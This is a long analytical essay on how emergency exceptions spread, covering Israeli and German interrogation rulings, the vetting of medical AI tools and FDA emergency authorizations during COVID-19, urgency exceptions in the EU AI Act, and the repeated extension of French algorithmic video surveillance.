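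Seven weeks later, Attorney General Elyakim Rubinstein said he would consider not prosecuting an interrogator who had faced a concrete danger of severe harm and had no reasonable alternative. In each case he would look at which superiors had approved the act, and he thought it appropriate for the Shin Bet to have its own guidelines on consultation and permission. The danger had to be certain and specific, routine intelligence-gathering did not count as necessity, and the necessity defence could never cover torture as the UN convention defines it. The Shin Bet scrapped its old permit system and wrote the new guidelines.

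### What the later rulings changed

The case of As'ad Abu Ghosh came close to the ticking-bomb story. Soldiers arrested him on 3 September 2007 on suspicion of being an explosives expert for Hamas. His interrogators consulted their superiors and used what the state called pressure techniques on 4 and 5 September. Abu Ghosh said these included beatings, painful positions and threats to his family, while the state confirmed some special methods and denied others. He named a man he had given an explosive vest. That man's interrogation led to another suspect, who took his interrogators to the vest on 22 September. It was hidden in a street in central Tel Aviv for a suicide bomber to collect. The dates are from the Supreme Court of Israel's December 2017 decision in *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General*.

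The judges declined to order a criminal investigation. They agreed with the Attorney General that the methods did not amount to torture and that the interrogators could rely on necessity. They added that even if the interrogators had not been convinced that Abu Ghosh knew about this particular vest, "they would have been allowed to apply the exceptional interrogation methods". The legal scholar Elena Chachko, who translated the passage in *'Pressure Techniques' and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations* (2017), thought it read more like an authorization than an excuse.

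She also called it a hard case, because the bomb was real and the interrogators' actions prevented an attack. Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, agreed in Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine* that finding the vest had probably saved many lives. But he doubted that anyone had shown an attack to be imminent, since 16 days passed between the harsh interrogation and the breakthrough. He also doubted that lawful questioning would have been too slow. Nils Melzer, the UN's special rapporteur on torture, rejected the reasoning altogether. In a statement that Scoop (2018) republished, he said the methods certainly amounted to torture.

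A case a year later was much further from the ticking-bomb scenario. In September 2012, when Firas Tbeish had been in detention for more than ten months, new intelligence suggested that he knew where Hamas had hidden more than ten weapons and that his network planned to use them in another attack. Interrogators used "special means" on him on two days. He told them about the weapons, and his information helped them get another man to admit planning a kidnapping. Tbeish said they had shaken him until he lost consciousness, punched him and held him in painful positions. The interrogators denied most of this, and the judges accepted an official finding that the interrogation was not torture.

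In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), Justice Yosef Elron held that the necessity defense could apply even though nobody knew when the attack would take place. Hidden weapons and an intention to use them were enough. Justice Isaac Amit agreed with the result but acknowledged that this was not "a classic 'ticking bomb'". The judges also read the Shin Bet's secret guidelines and upheld them, reasoning that the guidelines specified whom interrogators should consult and what they should record, and did not authorize force in advance.

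| Limit | Position in the 1999 ruling | Later position | Who moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | Possibly weeks away, if the danger is certain | May be unknown | Supreme Court, 2018 |
| Link to a particular attack | A danger certain to materialize, such as a planted bomb | Interrogators need not suspect the particular device (2017); hidden weapons and an intention to use them suffice (2018) | Supreme Court |
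| Rules written in advance | None without a new law | Internal guidelines on consultation and record-keeping | Attorney General and Shin Bet, from 1999; Supreme Court approved in 2018 |
| Test of the necessity claim | A defence for an interrogator facing charges, with guidelines for the prosecutor | The Attorney General may accept it after an internal inquiry, with no criminal investigation | Supreme Court, 2017 and 2018 |

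The largest single step in loosening the requirement of imminence came in 1999, when the justices accepted that the act must be immediate but the danger need not be. Critics are right that later rulings loosened the requirement further, but the later judges had only to decide how distant and how vague the danger could be.

The judges had reasons for each step. Elron argued that an interrogator who has to consult experienced superiors is less likely to use force wrongly, and that those superiors could face charges themselves. In *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, Chachko (2018) criticizes the outcome but concedes that it would make no sense to forbid interrogators to ask for advice. She also notes that the judges relied on secret evidence, which may have made the danger look more definite than it does in the published judgment.

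Interrogators also appear to use force much less than they used to. The state told the judges in both cases that its interrogators had relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of terrorism interrogations, and Amit wrote that the circumstances and methods had changed since 1999. Chachko accepts that the use of force has fallen significantly. The 1999 ruling therefore seems to have protected many detainees, even though later judges widened the exception it left. Accountability did not improve to match. Shany counted hundreds of complaints but no prosecutions by 2017, and the first criminal investigation of Shin Bet interrogators became public only around the time of the Tbeish ruling.

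### Frankfurt, 2002

On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy from a Frankfurt banking family and demanded a ransom. The police watched him collect it and arrested him on 30 September, but he would not tell them where the boy was. The next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, feared that the boy was close to death and ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain. Gäfgen soon told the police where to look, and they found the boy's body. Gäfgen had killed him on the day of the kidnapping. The case later came before the European Court of Human Rights as *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010).

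Daschner was far better placed than most officials who believe they face a ticking bomb. He had the right man, who knew where the boy was, and the threat made the man reveal it quickly and truthfully. But Daschner's most basic belief, that the boy could still be saved, was false, and nobody could check it without first finding the boy.

A defender can fairly reply that this was bad luck rather than bad judgment. Daschner had good reason to hope, and if the boy had been alive, the threat might well have saved him. The case does not refute that reply, but it shows that an official can get a lot right and still harm a prisoner without saving anyone, and most officials who invoke an emergency will know less than Daschner did.

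Daschner recorded his order in the police file. In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting it. The judges rejected the plea of necessity but took the men's motive into account and gave them only a caution and suspended fines. Gäfgen was by then serving a life sentence for murder. The court that tried him had excluded the confessions he made before trial, as the Human Rights Guide's *Gäfgen v. Germany* explains, and convicted him mainly on a new one he made in court.

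A majority of the European judges held that the threat was inhuman treatment but not severe enough to be torture, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*. They also found Gäfgen's trial fair. The prohibition on such treatment allows no exemption even when someone else's life is at risk, a conclusion the German lawyer Stephan Ast supports in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*. The majority also criticized Germany for failing to punish the officers adequately, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). In a partly dissenting opinion published by the Court (2010), some judges asked what purpose this served when German courts had already acknowledged the violation in 2003 and 2004.

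This is close to what Gross proposed. An official broke the law to save a life, admitted it and let others judge him. His light sentence shows a weakness in the proposal, because an official who expects a caution has less reason to be sure before acting. But the German court treated his motive as a reason for leniency, not as guidance for future officers, so the ban remained in force.

### How the exception spread

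In Israel, the pressure to widen the exception came largely from interrogators' reasonable demand to know beforehand whether they would face prosecution. Rubinstein wrote that agents of the state were entitled to some legal certainty. But offering that certainty requires describing in advance when force will be excused, and an organization that has such a description will naturally add approvals, records and a chain of command. An approval then counts in the interrogator's favour when someone complains. By that stage the exception has become a procedure, although every official involved may sincerely believe that each case is an emergency.

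The cases that reached the courts led them to widen the exception further. In both Abu Ghosh and Tbeish, the interrogations had led to weapons. The judges had no comparable evidence from interrogations that found nothing, and the state could use the wording they chose for a strong case in a weaker one.

These cases don't show how fast exceptions spread. The Shin Bet used force in secret before 1987, so nobody can say how much the Landau rules increased its use. B'Tselem's estimate covers one period, and the state gave no figures for its "tiny percentage". After 1999 the legal exception widened while interrogators apparently used it less, so the wording of a rule is a poor measure of how often people rely on it. Israel also faced repeated attacks and had a permanent interrogation service, unlike many institutions that grant exceptions. The Frankfurt case is a single event, so it cannot show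 that prosecuting Daschner deterred anyone else.

This mechanism doesn't depend on violence. Before releasing an unvetted AI system in a crisis, a company engineer will also want assurance that they won't be fired or sued for it. The company's lawyers can give that assurance only by writing down when a review may be skipped.

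## Medical AI in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, hospitals were filling with patients who had a new disease, tests were scarce, and doctors could not tell which patients would need a ventilator the next day. Researchers and companies offered AI tools meant to diagnose COVID-19 from a chest scan or predict which patients would get worse. Other researchers have since examined many of these tools, and their findings give some idea of how often a tool offered in a real emergency is ready for use.

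### What reviewers found in the models

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) first searched for new covid-19 prediction models on 13 March 2020, and the medical journal BMJ published their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, on 7 April. It was a "living" review, which they updated as more papers appeared. In the first update, they rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

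The reviewers judged bias with PROBAST, a four-part checklist covering whether the patients studied resemble those the tool is meant for, whether doctors would have the input data when they need a prediction, whether the researchers measured the outcome properly, and whether the statistical analysis was sound. A model with a high risk of bias will probably do worse in practice than its makers reported, though the rating does not prove that the model fails.

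The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues covered 731 models or tests of models, from papers published up to February 2021. It concentrated on the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how an illness would go. Of these, 545 were at high risk of bias, 32 were at unclear risk and 29 were at low risk. Twenty-two of the 29 were tests of existing scores, all from one study at one British centre, so the low-risk total makes the field look more successful than it was. Only 7 of the 381 newly developed models were at low risk.

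The most common fault was too little data. Researchers typically built a model from about 400 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome they wanted to predict. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its sample and fail on new patients. Wynants and colleagues found eight models that performed adequately in sound studies, including the QCovid models, which estimate the British public's risk of hospital admission and death. They still wanted further tests of all eight, because new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment can make a good model inaccurate.

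The record for chest imaging was worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. Most of these failed a quality check, often because the researchers had not explained how they chose their final model or prepared the images. None of the 61 remaining papers described a model fit for clinical use. In one, the researchers had tested their model on images that included its training images.

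Both reviews cover only published research. Most of these models may never have been used in patient care, and some hospitals used tools that nobody had described in a scientific paper.

### Models that recognized the source of a scan

Many of the imaging models failed for a reason that was not visible in their accuracy figures. Roberts and colleagues found several papers in which the scans without COVID-19 came from children. A model trained on such data can score well by telling adults from children, without detecting the disease.

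DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed how this happens. They copied the method behind several well-known models. Their 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from journal articles and websites, and their 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the films, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

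The trained model did very well on X-rays it had not seen from the same two sources, but it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most influenced the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small letters radiographers use to mark left and right. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 shifted with them. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the picture, where it tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimate.

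Drawing both groups of patients from one region did not solve the problem, since a model trained only on the Valencia images also did badly elsewhere. Testing a model at a second hospital does not always reveal the problem either. If patients with COVID-19 are more often men at both hospitals, a model that recognizes men will seem to work at both.

Researchers now have better tools for finding these faults before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes software that checks whether image sharpness or contrast alone can separate positive scans from negative ones. Either property could separate them in COVIDx, a popular public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that sorts large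 sets of X-rays and flags some for a person to inspect.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. In 2017 it released the Deterioration Index, a model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. A high score means the patient is likely to need intensive care or an emergency team soon, or to die. Epic had built the index before COVID-19 existed, so using it on COVID-19 patients was new, and no outside group had published a test of it.

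Dozens of hospitals used the index for COVID-19 anyway. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) reported that their doctors said they could not wait for a validation process that can take months or years. OR Manager's *AI system used to predict decline in critically ill COVID-19 patients* (2020) reported that the index could give up to 40 hours' warning of a life-threatening event. In Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), a doctor in Washington state said that it was "helping save lives". But one doctor's impression is not enough to tell which patients the index saved and which the nurses would have noticed without it.

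An independent test could be done within months. *Validating a widely implemented deterioration index model among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Singh et al., 2020) used the records of people admitted to one large academic hospital between 9 March and 7 April 2020, and the first results were public by early June at the latest. The journal version, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), extended the period to 20 May 2020.

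*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) later covered eight hospitals in the American Midwest, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven earlier studies. The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

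| Patients | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, University of Michigan, spring 2020 | 392 | 0.79 |
| COVID-19, second Michigan study | 607 | 0.80 |
| COVID-19, MIT study | 500 | 0.63 |
| All adult inpatients, eight Midwestern hospitals, 2021 | 13,737 | 0.69 per hospital stay, 0.76 per prediction |
| Seven studies pooled | 542,983 hospital stays | 0.79 |
| Epic's own tests at three sites | not given | 0.80 |

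On average the index did about as well as Epic had reported, although the pooled figure leaves out the weaker results from the Midwest. The average also doesn't show how many deteriorating patients the index missed or how many false alarms it raised. At one cut-off in the Michigan data, about three-quarters of the patients the index flagged deteriorated, but it flagged only 39 per cent of all those who did. In the Midwestern hospitals, a cut-off low enough to catch half of the deteriorations produced 48 warnings for every correct one.

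The doctors who relied on the index in April 2020 were therefore roughly right about its accuracy, at least in Michigan, but they had little way of knowing it. Epic's own claims were not a reliable guide, because they did not hold up as well for its other products. For its model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Patel and colleagues found 0.65.

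These studies measured predictions, not whether patients lived longer. When Byrd and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of records, they judged 39 of 43 deteriorations clearly or probably unpreventable. The sample was small and few of the patients had COVID-19, but the result suggests that even a perfect warning would often have failed to prevent deterioration.

### How emergency use authorization works

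Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorization for a drug or medical device before its ordinary review is complete. The authorization can cover an unapproved product or a new use of an approved one. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorization 79 days later.

The US health secretary first determines that an emergency exists, then declares that it justifies emergency use of a class of products. For COVID-19, the secretary made the determination on 4 February 2020 and the declaration for medical devices on 24 March. The declaration only allows the FDA to consider products one at a time, so officials decide whether there is an emergency separately from whether a particular product would help.

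In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a product if it is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective". This is a lower standard than ordinary drug approval, which requires substantial evidence that the drug works. When the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine on 28 March, it had laboratory experiments on infected cells, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a non-randomized French study of 20 patients.

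Officials must also conclude that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. They relied on long experience of using the drug to treat malaria, lupus and arthritis. Finally, there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative, and COVID-19 had no approved treatment in March 2020.

An authorization comes with conditions. Doctors could give hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile only to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial. The FDA must also keep reviewing new evidence, as it explained in *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020), and it can revise or revoke the authorization.

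On 15 June the FDA (2020) revoked its emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine. A large randomized trial had found that the drug had no effect on deaths, time in hospital or the need for a ventilator. A smaller trial of 150 patients had found that it did not clear the virus any faster. Reports of serious heart problems also continued.

A longer review in March could not have found any of that, because the trials had not yet produced results. But the FDA gave another reason that did not depend on new trials. In an analysis submitted on 15 May, its pharmacologists re-examined the laboratory studies it had relied on in March and concluded that the authorized doses would leave too little of the drug in the lungs to act on the virus. If the FDA had asked for this analysis in March, it might not have authorized the drug.

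Wechsler (2020), in *FDA Seeks to Restore Credibility with EUA Revocation for HCQ*, recounts that doctors and scientists had attacked the authorization from the start for its lack of evidence. The FDA replied that doctors were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine widely, which threatened the supply for trials and for patients who took it for other diseases. Dershowitz argued for torture warrants in much the same way, but the argument is more convincing here because the authorization had narrow terms and officials withdrew it when the evidence turned against the drug. After the withdrawal, patients who had started treatment could still finish it, and the drug stayed on the market for its approved uses.

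### The AI products that the FDA authorized

Four AI products appear in the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023), a list of miscellaneous emergency authorizations. The first was CLEWICU, which predicts whether a patient in intensive care will need a breathing tube or drugs to support blood pressure within the next eight hours. COVIage, another prediction tool, followed in September 2020. The Tiger Tech monitor, an armband that screens people for signs of infection, was authorized in March 2021, and ELEFT, which screens for weak hearts, in March 2023. Epic's index is not on the list. Hospitals already had it in their records software and could start using it for COVID-19.

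In its letter authorizing CLEWICU, the FDA (2020) accepted a test on past patients' records as sufficient evidence. It waived the usual manufacturing rules but required the company to report any harm, record which hospitals had the software, and state in its advertising that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved it. The authorization was for treating COVID-19, but the FDA did not restrict it to COVID-19 patients, because it thought hospitals could not feasibly separate them from other patients. The Israeli health ministry had been more cautious, letting three medical centres use CLEWICU for the duration of the crisis or until the end of 2020.

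The armband shows how a regulator can shorten a review and still continue it. Its sensors measure the pulse in the upper arm, and a machine-learning model looks for signs of abnormal clotting, which can accompany COVID-19. The FDA (2021) had two studies, one in a hospital and one in a school. In the hospital, the device correctly identified 98.6 per cent of 69 infected people and 94.5 per cent of 398 uninfected people. In the school it made no mistakes, but only seven people were infected, so its true detection rate could still have been about 60 per cent.

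Even if the hospital figures held, the device would give many false alarms where infection is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 are infected, it would flag nearly all of them along with about 54 healthy people, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings would be right. The FDA allowed the device only as a second check after a temperature reading. It also required the company to compare 100 positive and 1,000 negative results with laboratory tests within a year of starting distribution, and to submit the first batch after six months.

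The FDA also relaxed enforcement of the ordinary rules for some kinds of device. These exceptions were looser and harder to trace because each policy covered a type of product, so makers needed no individual letter. The policies are no longer in effect.

The individual authorizations have lasted longer. The general public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the device authorizations rest on a separate declaration, which remained in force. In June 2026 the health secretary determined that this declaration was no longer justified. According to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), the remaining COVID-19 device authorizations lapse on 26 December 2026, more than six and a half years after the declaration. A company can usually keep selling its device if the FDA has accepted an application for ordinary review by then. CLEW's system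 already has ordinary FDA clearance to predict unstable blood pressure, as BioWorld reported.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called emergency powers "temporary and targeted" when he announced the end of the declarations, in a statement carried by Respiratory Therapy. The authorizations were targeted, since each covered a named product and use, but "temporary" is harder to defend. Officials authorized the heart-screening tool only eight weeks before the public health emergency ended, and the authorization could outlast the emergency by three and a half years because the law required someone to end the declaration but set no deadline.

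### Would a faster review have caught the failures?

Most of the published models could be vetted quickly. The BMJ accepted the first version of the living review 18 days after the reviewers' first search. The reviewers needed no new patients, because the small samples and unsuitable comparison groups were visible in the papers. Finding a shortcut in an X-ray model takes more work, but DeGrave and colleagues needed only about five hours to train each of their models. The harder part in March 2020 would have been getting enough scans from a second hospital.

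In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of a defect was very high, a review would probably have found it, and waiting a few weeks would have lost little because so few of the models worked. A faster review would not have produced better models, because researchers needed larger and better patient datasets to build them. Wynants and colleagues therefore called for hospitals to share their data.

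Epic's index is a harder case, and the doctors who refused to wait had a serious argument. Singh and colleagues needed four weeks of admissions for their first test. In a city at the peak of the first wave, many patients could die in that time without whatever benefit the index had to offer. Unlike a harmful drug, which can't be taken back once a patient has swallowed it, the index only gave advice that doctors could ignore. The same emergency power that released hydroxychloroquine also released the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, after large trials but before full approval, and the ordinary process would have delayed them.

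Two things weaken the argument for the index. A low score might lead staff to watch a patient less closely, so a wrong prediction can do harm even when a doctor makes the final decision. Hospitals also had an alternative from before the pandemic in NEWS2, a simple score that nurses can work out from pulse, breathing, temperature and a few other signs. When researchers at the British centre compared 22 existing scores on 411 COVID-19 patients, NEWS2 was one of the two best at predicting deterioration. The benefit of using Epic's index early was therefore only whatever it added to a score like NEWS2, which nobody had measured by April 2020.

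Hospitals also had options between using the index at once and leaving it off. The eight Midwestern hospitals switched it on in 2020 but hid the scores from staff, to compare its predictions with what happened to their own patients. A hospital under more pressure could have shown doctors the scores from the first day and made the same comparison while using them. Epic made this easier in May 2020 by releasing an update to help hospitals measure the index's performance (Epic, 2020). By then more than 50 health systems were using the index, and unlike the maker of the armband, none of them had a regulator's deadline for reporting what they found.

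## Urgency exceptions in the EU AI Act and French video surveillance

The FDA handled AI in the pandemic with an emergency power that Congress had written for medical products in general. The European Union instead wrote emergency exceptions into its AI law, the AI Act of 2024. Article 46 lets national authorities allow a high-risk AI system into use before its conformity assessment is finished. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. In urgent cases, both articles let officials start using a system before they ask for approval.

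The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which left both exceptions unchanged. The regulation does not amend Article 46. It adds two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child abuse material. It also postpones many of the Act's other duties, so for now the exceptions do not work quite as lawmakers planned.

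### Use before the assessment is finished

Under Article 46, anyone who wants an exception from conformity assessment normally has to ask a market surveillance authority first. This national body enforces product rules and may allow a specific high-risk system into use in its own country. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* requires "exceptional reasons" of public security, or of protecting life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

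The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, training data and human oversight. This test is stricter than the American "may be effective" standard for emergency use. It is also odd, because the authority must decide that the system complies before anyone has finished assessing whether it does. The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If one of them objects within 15 days, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. If the Commission decides it was not, the authority must withdraw it.

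Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. Springlex's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* says they may start using a high-risk system without permission in an urgent situation, for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. The company in the hospital example could not use this route, and it would need the slower one only if the Act classed its repair agent as high-risk, since otherwise there would be no conformity assessment to waive.

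Suppliers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The Omnibus notes that, among these uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, which analyse faces and other bodily features. The authority considering a request may therefore be the first outsider to examine the system, so the slow route can bring more independent scrutiny than the ordinary rule. The fast route delays that scrutiny until the system is already running.

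### Live facial recognition

A live facial recognition system compares the faces of people passing a camera with pictures of people the police are looking for. The Act allows police to use one in a public place only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
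- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Only part of this list resembles a ticking-bomb scenario. The third purpose is ordinary detective work, and a terrorist threat can be "foreseeable" without being imminent. Israel's Supreme Court also relaxed the imminence requirement for interrogators.

A court or an independent administrative authority must normally approve each use in advance, and its decision binds the police. The court or authority must find the search necessary and proportionate, and limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and who is sought. The member state must also have passed its own law allowing such searches. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the state must send those rules to the Commission within 30 days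 of adopting them, and may make them stricter than the Act.

| | Article 46, ordinary route | Article 46, urgent route | Article 5, urgent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional reasons of security, health, environment or key assets | Urgent reasons of public security, or an imminent threat to life or safety | Urgency, for one of the three purposes |
| Who decides | Market surveillance authority | The same authority, afterwards | Court or independent authority, afterwards |
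| Deadline for asking | Before use | During or after use, "without undue delay" | Within 24 hours |
| If the answer is no | The system stays out of use | Stop at once and discard all results and outputs | Stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs |

### How approval after the fact works

After-the-fact approval is a compromise between Dershowitz's warrants and Gross's absolute ban. The law allows officials in advance to start using a system in an emergency, and someone else later judges whether there was one. This suits cases where even a short wait would defeat the purpose, such as a search for a kidnapped child.

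Article 5 requires police to request approval within 24 hours, but the Act sets no time limit for the court's answer. Suppose police switch on a system at six on Monday evening and request approval at five the next evening. If the judge refuses on Thursday, the cameras may have scanned a railway station for three days without a valid reason.

How much the police lose from a refusal depends on what they found. If they found nobody, they lose nothing by deleting the data. If the search led to an arrest, deletion cannot undo the arrest or make the officers forget where they saw the suspect. Deletion matters most when prosecutors want to use the match as evidence. The German court in the Gäfgen case similarly refused to use the confessions he made before his trial. Deletion also benefits the people whose faces the cameras scanned by mistake, though they will probably never know.

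A judge who knows that the police found the child will be reluctant to call the search unnecessary. But Article 5 requires a judge to review every urgent search, including those that find nobody, so judges should also see the kind of failures missing from the Israeli cases.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and Article 46 since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*. However, the Omnibus postponed the duty that Article 46 makes exceptions to. The requirements for the Act's listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The exception therefore came into force at least sixteen months before the rule, so nobody needs it yet and there should be no use of it to report.

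The Act already limits the purposes for which police may use facial recognition to search a crowd, but because of the delay, its requirements on the software's accuracy and testing do not apply until December 2027. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if the system was in use before the requirements took effect and its design has not changed significantly.

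It is unclear whether any police force has used the urgent route in Article 5. National authorities that are notified of live searches must report on them to the Commission every year, including how many requests courts decided and the results. The Commission then publishes combined figures. But the Act does not require the reports to separate searches that began before approval from those that began after it. If they don't, outsiders cannot tell whether the urgent route remains rare.

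### The Paris experiment and its evaluation

France passed its law on algorithmic video surveillance on 19 May 2023, fourteen months before the Paris Olympics. The software analyses images from security cameras and drones and alerts staff when it detects certain events, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden movement in a crowd. The law forbids it from using facial recognition, so Article 5 of the AI Act does not cover it. The law allowed the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events, and only to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It was an experiment that would end on 31 March 2025.

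Civil liberties groups objected from the start. OLN (2023), a French digital rights coalition, argued that the software interfered with constitutional rights and that the law was invalid. The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the surveillance article in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). One of the decision's several reservations applies to that article and requires officials to end an authorization as soon as the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

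A committee led by Christian Vigouroux evaluated the experiment. In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 2 février 2026* (2026), a deputy quoted the committee's findings that performance varied by use and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain and needed improvement. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net recalls in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the committee criticized both the effectiveness and the usefulness of the software.

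Mixed results from a trial can be a reason to stop it or to continue it. In its own review, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, the French Senate took the view that the software needed more time, and called in the title for playing "extra time" after the Games.

### Three attempts to extend it

Parliament first added an extension of the experiment to a bill on public transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had no link, even indirect, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounted in a later submission to the Council. The ruling concerned legislative procedure and did not decide whether the surveillance was justified. The experiment had already expired, and for almost a year France had no law permitting it. During that gap, a deputy said that some towns had such software anyway, according to the Assemblée nationale's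 *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025).

The government then put an extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Socialist deputies tried to remove it in December 2025 with *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but the committee rejected the amendment. In an Assemblée nationale committee record, the deputy reporting on the bill argued that the authorities had run out of time to prepare in 2024 and should start earlier. She also admitted that the new dates would not cover the Games. The law of 20 March 2026 revived the experiment until 31 December 2027, more than two years before the 2030 Games begin.

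Two months later, the upper house was already debating another extension, as part of a public order bill known as Ripost that also dealt with illegal raves and street racing. In June the lower house's law committee voted to delete the extension by adopting *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which cited the evaluation. The government proposed restoring the extension, and Parliament passed the bill with it included on 21 July, when the previous extension still had seventeen months to run. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The experiment now runs until 31 December 2030.

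The new law also allows the software in more places. The final text published by the Sénat covers buildings and places open to the public that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify. In September, La Quadrature du Net wrote that the list was still unknown and could affect every town in France.

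An authorization lasts a month for an event and up to three months for a place in exceptional circumstances, and both can be renewed. For places permanently at risk, the July text allowed the software to run for as long as the cameras themselves are authorized. La Quadrature du Net mentions only the three-month limit in its summary of the law after the Council's ruling, so I am not certain the longer period is still in the law. Even under the three-month limit, the group expects repeated renewals to make the surveillance almost permanent.

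### The arguments for and against

Supporters said the purposes had not changed. The software may still be used only to prevent terrorism and serious threats to safety. A right-wing group in the Assemblée nationale also called it useful in practice. A railway station or a place of worship can be as exposed as a stadium, so it is reasonable to ask why the law should protect only events.

Opponents replied that nobody had shown the software to work. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, made this point when they tried to restore the 2027 end date. Another deputy, Molac (2026), objected in *Amendement n°CL268* that Parliament had only just renewed the experiment and that it was too early to renew it again. Others wanted to keep the software away from political and trade union demonstrations, where people might stay at home if they thought cameras were analysing their behaviour.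 In their amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, they complained that a measure presented as exceptional for the Games was now set to last.

La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each extension is too minor to provoke a full public debate. It also argues that officials interpret the risk of terrorism very broadly, citing Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and football matches. The concerts are a poor example, because in August 2024, three months after Swift performed in Paris, organizers cancelled her Vienna concerts over a planned terrorist attack.

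Deputies also tried to use the Olympic law as a model for surveillance in shops. Paul Midy proposed letting shops use similar software, and *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026) limited its use to preventing theft and set an end date of 31 December 2031. A related amendment in the Assemblée nationale explicitly modelled its safeguards on the Olympic experiment. Midy later tried to add the plan to the Ripost bill, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it.

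### What the case shows about precedent creep

The Olympics were not an emergency, because France had known the date for years and had time to test the software before the Games. The case therefore can't show that fear or haste makes an exception spread, or how officials would behave after a real attack. The experiment was also partly a way of evaluating the software, so the software was not unvetted in every sense. Extending a trial to collect better evidence can be sensible.

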